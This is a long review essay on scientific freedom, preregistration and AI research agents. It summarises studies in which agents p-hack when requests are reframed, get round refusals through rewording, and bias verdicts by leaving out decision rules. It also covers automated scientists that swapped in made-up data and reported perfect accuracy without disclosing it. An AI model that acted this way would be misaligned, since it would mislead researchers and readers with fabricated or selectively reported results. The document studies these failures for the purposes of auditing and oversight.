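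Watching people closely need not make them cautious. In the model, scientists need prompt feedback to know when to give up on the new method, and reviews do harm when the funder punishes the early failures they reveal. Seeing the work can even help, because an employer who knows which method a worker used can reward the attempt directly. An employer who sees everything has no need to pay for results at all. In practice, though, a supervisor may see each step and still be unable to tell a promising new method from a mistake. If that supervisor approves only the steps they recognize, workers will learn to stick to those.

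A laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso removes some of the doubts about the Howard Hughes comparison, because the experimenters assigned the pay schemes. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could experiment with its location and recipe. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success ended up at the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid by performance throughout. The task was much easier than finding a new line of research in biology.

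Evidence from working scientists is less encouraging. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham, in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), offered academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. This fits Manso's model, since a long grant doesn't protect someone who could lose their job before it ends. The effects were small, and Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how they then do research. If so, selection may explain more of the Howard Hughes result than the matching suggests.

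### Choosing experiments at random

Manso's model treats exploration as a single choice, but a free scientist still has to decide which experiments to run. *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, by Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman, uses simulations to compare ways of choosing them.

The simulated world is a large set of possible observations that fall into clusters. Each observation has 20 or 100 measurable features. A group of five or ten artificial scientists makes 300 observations, one at a time. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and uses them to approximate the original. The scientists can share data or theories.

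Some groups of simulated scientists looked for observations that would confirm their theories, and others for observations that would falsify them. A third kind of group made observations where its members' theories disagreed, a fourth looked for observations unlike any it had seen, and a fifth chose at random. Over more than 11,000 simulations, random choice produced the theories that best described the scientists' whole world. It still did best when the scientists started with some accurate knowledge.

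Scientists who let a theory guide their experiments were also worse at noticing their own failure. Their theories fitted the data they had collected very well, because those data were narrow and easy to explain. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), which accompanied the study's journal publication, Dubova calls this an "illusion of progress". A held-out test might not expose the problem, because if the same scientist collects the test data in the same way, those data will be just as narrow.

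Something similar seems to have happened in economics. A commenter on *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (Jessica, 2022) describes an old dispute over whether people play games as the theory of Nash equilibrium predicts, with each player choosing the best response to the others. Believers and sceptics both ran experiments, and each camp's results supported its own view because it had picked games that suited it from the endless possibilities. Some researchers responded by testing the theory on randomly selected games.

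Jessica, the blogger who later helped review the retracted replicability paper, finds random sampling appealing but doubts anyone can do it without a theory. To pick an experiment at random, a researcher needs a list of possible experiments, and drawing up that list involves deciding what might matter. In the school study, for example, someone would have to decide whether the list included different towns, start times or ways of measuring attendance. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-free experiments are probably unachievable, but that perfect attempts at falsification may be too. She added that the team had expected falsification to win.

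Another commenter objected that scientists want theories that are accurate about what is useful, rather than about everything. The simulation does not capture that goal, because it scores theories on how well they describe the whole world, and a random sample tends to resemble the whole. Someone looking for the one compound in ten thousand that kills a bacterium would gain little from a theory that describes the other 9,999 perfectly.

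Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, tested the claim in a setting closer to a research agent's. They thought the original simulation, with its neural-network theories and tidy clusters, might not resemble real research. Their software ran a loop in which one program chose experiments, a second produced the data and a third fitted a simple statistical model. The data came from four established models of human thinking, such as a model of how people choose between gambles. Each run began with ten experiments and added ten more in each of 50 rounds.

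Random choice won in most comparisons, and again the other strategies seemed to do worse because they sampled too narrowly. For the gambles, however, looking for experiments that the current model would get wrong beat random choice. Dubova co-authored the study, so this refinement of the original claim comes from people sympathetic to it. The test also somewhat favored random choice, because it scored each model on the entire list of permitted experiments. Musslick and colleagues had fixed that list beforehand, which avoids Jessica's problem.

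A scientist who follows a random schedule does not choose any experiments, which is a stricter rule than most preregistered plans impose. These simulations therefore do not support leaving researchers free. If the result holds for research agents, it would support making them run some experiments they did not choose.

### Reproducible but wrong

Berna Devezer, whose later defence of reusing data appears in the discussion of preregistration, simulated a scientific community with colleagues in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2019). The simulated scientists search for the statistical model that generated their data. The community accepts one model at a time. A randomly chosen scientist proposes a rival, collects new data and keeps whichever model scores better on a standard measure.

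The scientists differ in how they choose the rival. Some repeat the previous experiment, others make a small change to the accepted model, and mavericks propose a model at random. Communities with many mavericks tended to find the true model sooner. But no single type of scientist was best at all three of finding the true model early, staying with it and getting reproducible results. A mixed community did reasonably well on each.

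The simulation also showed that a community can get reproducible results without approaching the truth. If the measure for comparing models tends to favour a particular wrong model, scientists who repeat the comparison will keep making the same mistake. A community may also hold the true model and still fail to reproduce a result, because the data are noisy.

The mavericks' advantage depends on the true model always being on a short list of candidates, where random guessing soon finds it. Real scientists cannot rely on this, because in most fields the list is endless and nearly all wild guesses are useless. The simulation also assumes that trying a bad model takes no more resources than trying a good one. The point about reproducibility is more robust because it requires only a shared bias.

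Replication may also be a weak check for a more practical reason. Devezer and Buzbas argue in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* that the results of most replication experiments depend on confounding factors as well as the effect under study, and so cannot be interpreted. That would weaken Coffman and Niederle's case for relying on cheap replications instead of detailed plans.

### Freedom among critics

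The best-known philosophical case against rules of method is Paul Feyerabend's *Against Method* (1975). Feyerabend argued that scientists had broken every such rule at some point, and that science had sometimes advanced because they did. Galileo, for example, defended the moving Earth when the evidence of the senses seemed to contradict it. Feyerabend meant his slogan "anything goes" as a joke about people who want a rule without exceptions, since only a rule that empty would fit the history, and not as advice to researchers. His argument counts against imposing one method on all of science, but it doesn't show that a rule for heart trials is a mistake.

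In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle together. Each one watches what the others have done and looks for the next piece they can place. Polanyi argued for leaving scientists free to coordinate this way. A central planner could not direct them well, in his view, because no single person knows enough to see every opportunity.

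Polanyi's and Feyerabend's arguments for free methods both assume that other people, who think differently, will test the results. Polanyi gave scientific opinion great authority over what journals print and whom universities appoint, and thought that researchers could enforce common standards by judging work in neighbouring fields. Feyerabend wanted many rival theories partly because a rival can reveal faults that a theory's supporters would never find.

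### An agent without a career

A research agent has no laboratory to keep open. If one of its ideas fails, its owner can run the agent again, and the failure uses up some computing time rather than five years of someone's career. So the main reason for sheltering human scientists from early failure does not apply while an agent is working.

The argument for long grants may apply while an agent is being trained. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If they score an agent on whether its first experiment works, it should learn to prefer the familiar method in the two-year example, for the same reason that a scientist on a one-year contract would. Scoring the whole project would favour the new method. But long projects produce few scores, and it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which of several hundred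 steps helped.

Manso's problem with bonuses for failure also applies to AI agents. Developers who reward an agent for bold attempts may get one whose attempts only look bold. Unlike the employer in Manso's model, they can see from a trace which method the agent used, so they could reward sensible exploration even when it fails. But the agent might then learn to produce traces that graders like.

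Critics are harder to supply. Human scientists disagree partly because they trained in different places and want different things to be true. Adding more copies of one model doesn't create the community that Polanyi had in mind, because the copies share the same errors and may settle on similar ideas.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gave this freedom to scientists with excellent records and reviewed their work after five years. Developers replace their AI models far more often than that, and a new model may behave differently from the one whose record justified the freedom.

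## AI agents as data analysts

An agent that analyses existing data has most of the freedom that preregistration takes away from people. Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested whether an agent's stated beliefs affect how it uses that freedom (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, 2026).

They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, short descriptions of a character for the agent to adopt. On immigration, one persona was a scientist who wants much tougher laws and the other was a scientist who wants them relaxed. Both personas ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither mentioned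 p-hacking or asked for a particular result.

Twenty agents with each persona worked on each question, for a total of 160 runs. The agents were copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, reviewing all its earlier results before choosing the next ten. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

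Agents with opposing personas reported different and often opposite conclusions on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose views on immigration were recorded and who had already analysed the same survey data. The teams estimated the change in support for welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Teams on opposite sides of the issue differed by 2.8 points on average, and opposing agents by about 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. But the agents' gap in Z statistics, which measure the strength of a result by dividing the estimate by its margin of uncertainty, was nearly nine times the human gap.

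The team then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The personas still disagreed, by 0.8 points. Their choices of method were therefore enough to produce opposing conclusions from data that contained no effect.

Reviewers passed most of the individual analyses. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, read a structured summary of each one and looked for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%), with similar rates for both personas. The gaps above come only from analyses that passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged a sample of 40, with three reviewers for each analysis, without knowing that an AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 (78%). This is a fairly weak test, since the human reviewers agreed with one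 another only weakly. But ordinary peer reviewers see about the same amount of detail and would probably have let most of these analyses through.

### Exploration and selection

Because the software logged every model, Miao and colleagues could trace where the bias came from. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap between their results then widened round by round as the agents explored different kinds of analysis. It widened again at the end, because the model an agent reported tended to suit its persona better than its last ten models did on average.

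In the traces, an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and planned to control for them. A human reviewer could accept either response as reasonable.

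The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most. Analyses tended to give negative results when they used the share of residents born abroad and positive results when they used recent net arrivals. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using net arrivals.

Deciding in advance what to measure did not eliminate the gap between the personas when Miao and colleagues tried it. They made every agent estimate the effect of the foreign-born share on a single combined score for welfare support, which removed two of the seven kinds of choice the agents had been making. Economists accept a similarly partial constraint when they register an outcome without an analysis plan, and Brodeur and colleagues found no detectable benefit from that either.

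### Measuring how unusual a result is

Miao and colleagues propose leaving the search free and reporting how unusual the chosen result is among the results that other defensible analyses would give. They call their measure the m-value, short for multiverse value, because statisticians call the set of reasonable analyses of one dataset a multiverse. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn from that set, then

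m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

A p-value describes how often chance in the data would produce such an extreme result if the analysis stayed the same. An m-value describes how often other analyses of the same data would produce one, so a small m-value means that few of them would have given a result so far from the middle.

Until recently, nobody could estimate this cheaply, because people rarely record the analyses they discard. Miao and colleagues use agents to do it, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

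1. A language model writes personas for, against and neutral on the question.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and the software logs every model they fit.
3. A reviewing agent removes analyses with serious errors.
4. The software counts how many of the remaining results are at least as high as the reported one and how many are at least as low, takes the smaller share and doubles it.

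Suppose the education ministry does this for the finding that older pupils at late-starting schools miss two fewer days a year. Half of its agents believe in later starts and half are sceptical, and together they produce 200 defensible analyses. Six of these, or 3%, show a reduction of two days or more, so m is 0.06.

| Analyses used for comparison | Number | Reduction of two days or more | m |
|---|---|---|---|
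| From believers | 100 | 5 | 0.10 |
| From sceptics | 100 | 1 | 0.02 |
| From both | 200 | 6 | 0.06 |

The same finding is not unusual among analyses by believers but is rare among those by sceptics, so an m-value means little unless the analyst also says which analyses it refers to and what share of them each kind makes up.

On the immigration question, the agents produced about 6,000 analyses for roughly $100, and 4,392 passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative. The middle 95% of all estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the typical 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of method added more uncertainty than chance differences in who answered the survey.

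Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses from the human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. They see this as a sign of selective reporting by people, but it could also mean that people and agents favour different methods for innocent reasons. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had tried.

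The analyses that agents produce depend heavily on their instructions. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, so some of the 4,392 analyses may exist only because an agent had to try something different. An agent given less guidance may vary less. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) describes a researcher who asked Claude Code to build a multiverse for an old study on image labelling, with little specific advice. Claude Code varied the statistical model, for example by changing the interactions between variables and the prior assumptions. In the immigration data, by contrast, some of the most consequential choices concerned what to measure and which countries to include.

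The set also depends on the review step, since a stricter reviewer would leave different analyses in it. There is some evidence that the choice of agent matters less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, the new m-values ranked the human analyses in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). The two sets also agreed on whether an analysis's m-value fell below 0.05 in 93% of cases, but calling every analysis ordinary would have agreed with the original set 86.5% of the time.

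An m-value also cannot show that a typical result is true. If most analysts leave out the same important factor, the one who includes it will get an unusual result and a small m-value. Similarly, Devezer's simulated scientists kept reproducing a result that a shared bias had caused. A fluke in the data can also make a false result look typical, because it will push most analyses in the same direction.

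### Beliefs and instructions

Miao and colleagues found that a belief was enough to change an agent's conclusions. Other experimenters have found that beliefs have little effect and that agents mostly change their analyses when someone asks them to.

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) reports on 640 sessions in which the two agents reanalysed data from four published political science studies that found little or no effect. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described the same search as a way to report uncertainty, they searched systematically through possible analyses, and the estimates grew more in studies whose designs left more analytic flexibility.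 A user can therefore get around an agent's refusal to p-hack by rewording the request, which makes the refusal a more fragile safeguard than a research design that leaves few choices.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four language models on three datasets. For one dataset, the question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They fixed the quantity to estimate, then varied the prompt in five steps, from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. From the first prompt to the last, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference, so most of the rise came from asking agents to look for support.

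Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read each run's full trace. The auditor rejected just over a fifth of the runs with the three milder prompts and more than half of those with the two that encouraged agents to seek confirmation. Miao's reviewers saw only summaries and could not tell the personas apart by quality. Traces may help to expose a deliberate search, though the comparison is rough because an instruction to p-hack is much cruder than a belief. Even among the runs that the auditor passed, the prompt shifted the conclusions.

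The sharpest disagreement is with *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which used the same immigration surveys as Miao and colleagues. The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt, and 20 times each with a prompt describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief changed which methods the agents used but barely changed their average estimates. The number of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance.

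Differences in design can probably explain much of this. Miao's agents had to fit 100 models each and were reminded to recall their perspective at the start of every round. Alizadeh's agents read their belief once, at the start, and decided for themselves how much to do. A typical Codex run in the neutral condition fitted 16 models. Miao's personas barely differed in the first round, so a short search should show little effect. Miao and colleagues also recorded the model that the agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models in a run, which cannot show bias in that choice. Finally, Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, which should give a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

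The studies also used different versions of the underlying language models, which may explain some of the disagreement. An agent's belief seems to matter most when the agent searches for a long time, sees its results as it goes and picks one at the end, so I think it would be too strong to call belief harmless.

The evidence on human analysts is also mixed. Bertran and colleagues note that the original study of the immigration teams, published in 2022, found no strong link between analysts' beliefs and their results. The human gap that Miao and colleagues used comes from a 2026 reanalysis of the same teams, which did find a link.

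### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a more direct prompt, asking the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's estimates changed little, with the average share that were negative and significant rising from 19% to 26%, a difference that chance could explain. But the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, that number rose from three to five.

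Going from estimates to a verdict requires a rule, such as "call the hypothesis supported if at least four of the six outcomes show a significant negative effect". With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule. With the confirmatory prompt, only eight did. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent reached its verdict mainly by leaving the rule out.

Their own counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Twelve of the confirmatory runs had no rule, and in at least ten of those the agent declared support. That leaves between six and eight supportive verdicts among the eight runs that did have a rule. With the neutral prompt, the agent declared support in none of the 11 runs with a rule. So a rule did not keep the prompt from influencing the verdict when the agent wrote the rule after the prompt had told it what to find. Some of the rules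 were easier to satisfy, and in one run the agent chose to count how many estimates pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant.

This seems easy to fix. Whoever commissions the analysis can write the rule before the agent starts, and a few lines of code can apply it to the estimates. The agent would still choose its methods but would no longer decide what counts as success. Some agents may need this less than others, since Codex barely changed its verdicts under the same prompt even though none of its neutral plans had contained a rule.

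Telling an agent to be sceptical is a poor safeguard against false positives, because harsh instructions can make it reject true findings. Balani and Panda gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied the instructions, collecting 480 responses. When they asked for brutal criticism of a real, well-supported effect, a second model, acting as judge, found that 97% of the reports wrongly cast doubt on it. With a neutral request, none did. When they asked for the strongest positive case from a study too small to settle anything, the reports mostly declined to claim an effect. The judge still marked all 30 as wrong, because they treated the lack of evidence as good evidence of no effect.

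### Committing before the next model exists

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a way to make preregistration meaningful when a language model does the measuring, for example by reading food diaries and judging on which day people ate less. Otherwise, a researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the model gives the desired answer.

Under the proposal, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the exact prompt, settings and analysis, along with a list of eligible future models. The confirmatory run uses the first eligible model released after registration, so the researcher cannot have tuned the prompt to it.

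The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified peer reviews from 2020 as written by AI or not, and the team took the true AI share to be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if its result differed from the true value by at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

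In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model (74%) failed on the next. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (73%) failed. The team also preregistered its own experiment, and six of seven hacks failed on the first eligible model released afterwards. A researcher who registered the most promising hack would still have failed at least 60% of the time. Real effects that the team added to the diary data held up on a new model about as often as in a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a new model was ten days.

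In the diary task, 27% of the hacks carried over, but the threshold for a hack was very low. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would meet it about 31% of the time, and about 24% of all the combinations of model and prompt in the paper's results met it. The earlier search therefore added almost nothing to a hack's chance of carrying over. In the review task, about 12% of all combinations met the threshold, compared with 26% of the hacks, so searching still roughly doubled the chance of a false result.

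The proposal would not help with the school study, because the attendance records are numbers, and a registered program that compares them will give the same answer no matter which model runs it. A new model provides new evidence only when its judgments are the data. A researcher at an AI company might also have access to the next model before its release.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* covers a related case, in which agents are the subjects of an experiment. To show how much room there is for p-hacking, it reports a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robustness check.

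Researchers using the paper's template register the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on retries and what they will do when a model refuses to answer. If they plan to test several prompts or models, they must list them all and report every result. The plan can also include rules for adapting, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. Researchers must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and confirm that they have not started collecting data.

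The paper quotes an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". The paper replies that these low costs are why hidden searches are so easy. I agree with the paper that a constraint is needed, but Horton's point still counts against one that relies on people's word, because anyone who can run the experiment for a dollar can also run it before preregistering.

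### When the agent has already looked

Suppose the agent in the school study secretly runs 20 independent analyses of a policy that has no effect. It has a 64% chance of finding at least one false positive. If it then registers the analysis that produced the false positive, rerunning it on the same data will give the same result. Registration would make the finding look more credible without making it more likely to be true.

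Asking for stronger statistical evidence does not solve this when analyses are so cheap. Each model in Miao's experiment cost about 1.6 cents. At a threshold of one in a thousand, an agent would need on average 1,000 independent tests to find a false positive, at a cost of about $16. Overlapping tests would raise the cost, but it would still be negligible to a determined researcher. The blog post *editorial screening when science is cheap* summarizes a theoretical model with the same implication. In that model, a stricter standard of evidence only makes researchers search harder, and editors can tell good results from bad ones only if the number of results researchers must disclose grows with the number of analyses they can run.

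Disclosure works only if the record is complete. A scaffold can log everything an agent does inside it, but the owner can run another copy elsewhere and submit only the tidier run. Selective reporting in papers written entirely by AI raises the same problem.

Controlling access to the data is a better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the agent or its owner being honest. The ministry could give the agent a description of the variables and some invented records in the same format, which would be enough to write and debug the code. The agent would file its code with the ministry's verdict rule already in place. The ministry would then run the code on the real records and publish the result. The time stamp on the plan would then be meaningful, because neither the agent nor its owner could have seen the result before the plan was filed.

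The ministry would also have to limit the number of attempts or correct for it. If it ran every plan it received, a user with 20 copies of an agent could submit 20 plans, and the search would move to the ministry's computers. The ministry could allow one plan per question, or publish the number of plans with the results and correct for it.

The ministry could hold back only the 100 schools for the final test and still let the agent explore data from the rest freely. The main drawbacks are a smaller sample for each stage and some administrative work. A plan written without seeing the held-out data may also fit them badly, for instance if those schools recorded absences differently.

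Custody can fail even when the ministry makes no mistakes, because a language model may have learned about the data during training. Data that have been public for years are the hardest to protect from this. In pilot runs, some of Bertran's agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the dataset they were given.

An agent might also have learned which methods tend to favour its side. In the immigration data, a program given only a description of each analysis could predict whether the estimate would be positive or negative with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An agent seeking a positive result could learn this pattern from older surveys, register an analysis based on net arrivals without looking at the new survey, and still have a good chance of getting that result.

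A held-out test would not expose that kind of bias, since the same measure would probably skew the result in the same direction in the new data. An m-value could expose it by showing that most other defensible analyses reach different results. A fluke that affects nearly every analysis of one sample would have an ordinary m-value, but fresh data would probably expose it. For a question like the school start time, the ministry could afford both checks, since it already has the records to hold back and the agents' analyses of immigration cost only about $100.

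## The AI Scientist and the proposal to require full logs

The agents that analysed the immigration surveys worked on a question and a dataset that people gave them. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, chooses its own research question in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes up the results as a paper. Its developers have removed most of the early limits on how it works, and outside researchers have examined what it does without them.

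### From templates to tree search

The first version of the AI Scientist, released in 2024, worked from a template, a program that a person had already written for one topic. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposed variations on the template, discarded any that were too close to published work, and planned up to five experiments on an idea that remained. It ran the experiments in order by editing the template, and made up to four attempts to repair code that crashed.

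The template kept the research close to code that a person understood, but someone had to write a new template for every topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) adds that running experiments in a fixed sequence often made them short-sighted.

The second version, from 2025, writes its own starting program instead of using a template. It explores a tree of experiments, in which each node holds a plan, the code and the results. A language model picks promising nodes, and the system extends several at once by refining working code or repairing broken code. The search still goes through four fixed stages: building a prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which matter. A language model chooses the best node at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts from it.

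### One accepted paper

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the template-free version to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed with the organizers. According to Lu and colleagues, the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions and the main conference 32%. The team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

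People did much of the selection. The system generated about 40 ideas, and the team picked three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper for each idea. Nobody edited the code or the text. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce one paper that passed peer review, and left its success rate for future work. The one acceptance is therefore little evidence of how a typical run performs, and a reader of the accepted paper could not tell how many others the team had discarded.

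The accepted paper reported that a method for training networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts did not help. The team inspected the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the network may have been trained on many of its test questions. The paper also misinterpreted one of its figures and drew a conclusion that another figure contradicted. The workshop reviewers had mainly criticized the thin justification and the narrow range of experiments. They could hardly have spotted the overlap from a four-page paper.

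Lu and colleagues report that the system's papers score higher with newer language models and with larger trees. The scores come from an automated reviewer, which they tested on human-written papers that the conference had already accepted or rejected. On papers from after the reviewer's training data ended, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers) was 66%, which matched the figure for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference.

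The automated reviewer did well on average because it seldom turned down a good paper, but it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, about the rate expected by chance. Human reviewers accepted 17%. A rising score from the automated reviewer is therefore only modest evidence of better research. The main article also does not directly compare the system with and without templates, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from freedom and how much from better models.

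### A test for four faults

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in the template-free AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system that can take a project from plan to paper. They suspected that the systems would pick easy datasets, train on test data, report whichever measure looked best, and choose experiments by their test scores.

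The team invented a task, so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepts or rejects. The rule might accept a row only if it contains exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The system under test must develop a method that learns to predict the result from examples. Because the team generated the data, it also knew how well an honest method could do.

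In the first test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets had meaningless names and came with the best scores that earlier methods had supposedly reached. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the earlier scores, and 18% when it could not.

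To test for training on test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hadn't trained on them should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test data during training in any of its 20 runs. However, The AI Scientist replaced the supplied data in five runs, either with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and reported 100% accuracy in three of them. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned the change, and some of The AI Scientist's papers also left it out.

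For the third test, the team defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that one looked worse. A system that chose measures to flatter its method would report the other. Agent Laboratory instead followed the order in which the prompt listed them. When the shape-based measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure looked worse. The AI Scientist usually reported both, but in 16 of 40 runs it replaced them with something else, such as a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no deliberate misuse, though a reader would still get results for a measure nobody had requested.

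The last test concerned the component that picks which experiment to develop or report. The team took five experiments from each of 20 projects that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. It then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that experiment before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

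### An error in the procedure

Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between versions of a method and keep the test data for one final measurement. Choosing by test score tends to make that measurement too high. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method on 1,000 test questions, and each version is right 70% of the time. Luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points. If it affects each version independently, the best of the 20 will score nearly 73% on average, although none is better than the others.

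In both systems, the developers had given the selecting component access to the test results, so the agent could make this mistake without breaking a rule. An agent that followed the procedure would repeat the mistake in every project, and an inspector who checked only for compliance would miss it. But a developer can correct it in all future projects by having the software withhold test scores until the selection is over. An agent that chose its own way of selecting results might make the same mistake in some projects and a different one in others.

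By contrast, the agents departed from what the team had asked for when they made undocumented changes to the data. Software that loads the full dataset itself would prevent at least some of these changes. But the procedure may have contributed here too, because The AI Scientist's tuning stage does not end until the code has run on at least two datasets, and Luo and colleagues had supplied only one for this test. That could have led the system to make up another.

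### Auditing the paper or the whole record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to identify those that did. The model read only the finished paper in one condition, and also had the logs of the run and all the generated code in the other.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper only | Accuracy with logs and code |
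|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as guessing when it had only the paper. Its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 when it had the full record. The score runs from 0 to 1, and missed faults and false alarms both lower it.

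Some of this improvement may be an artefact. Misused measures and training on test data were rare or absent in the real projects, so the team inserted them by hand, for example by editing the code and logs to mix the test set into the training set. Such an edit may leave few signs in the paper. But the auditor also improved on the other two faults, by 15 and 16.5 percentage points.

False alarms are the larger problem in using such an auditor. With the full record, it detected 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. Suppose a conference receives 100 AI-written papers, of which ten have one of these faults. The auditor would flag about eight of the ten and 27 of the other 90, so more than three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Editors could use it to help decide which papers to examine more closely, but not which to reject.

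Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code for every paper that an AI system produces autonomously, and that they audit this material. The comparison supports requiring the material more strongly than auditing it, because a stronger auditor may become available later but could only examine records that someone has kept.

### Open questions in 2026

These systems used models that are now old, and researchers have since given newer agents harder assignments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. One project concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was to design a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the kind it was built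 to handle. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computing power for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data unprincipled and the writing hard to follow. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results. David Africa, who graded the first project, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

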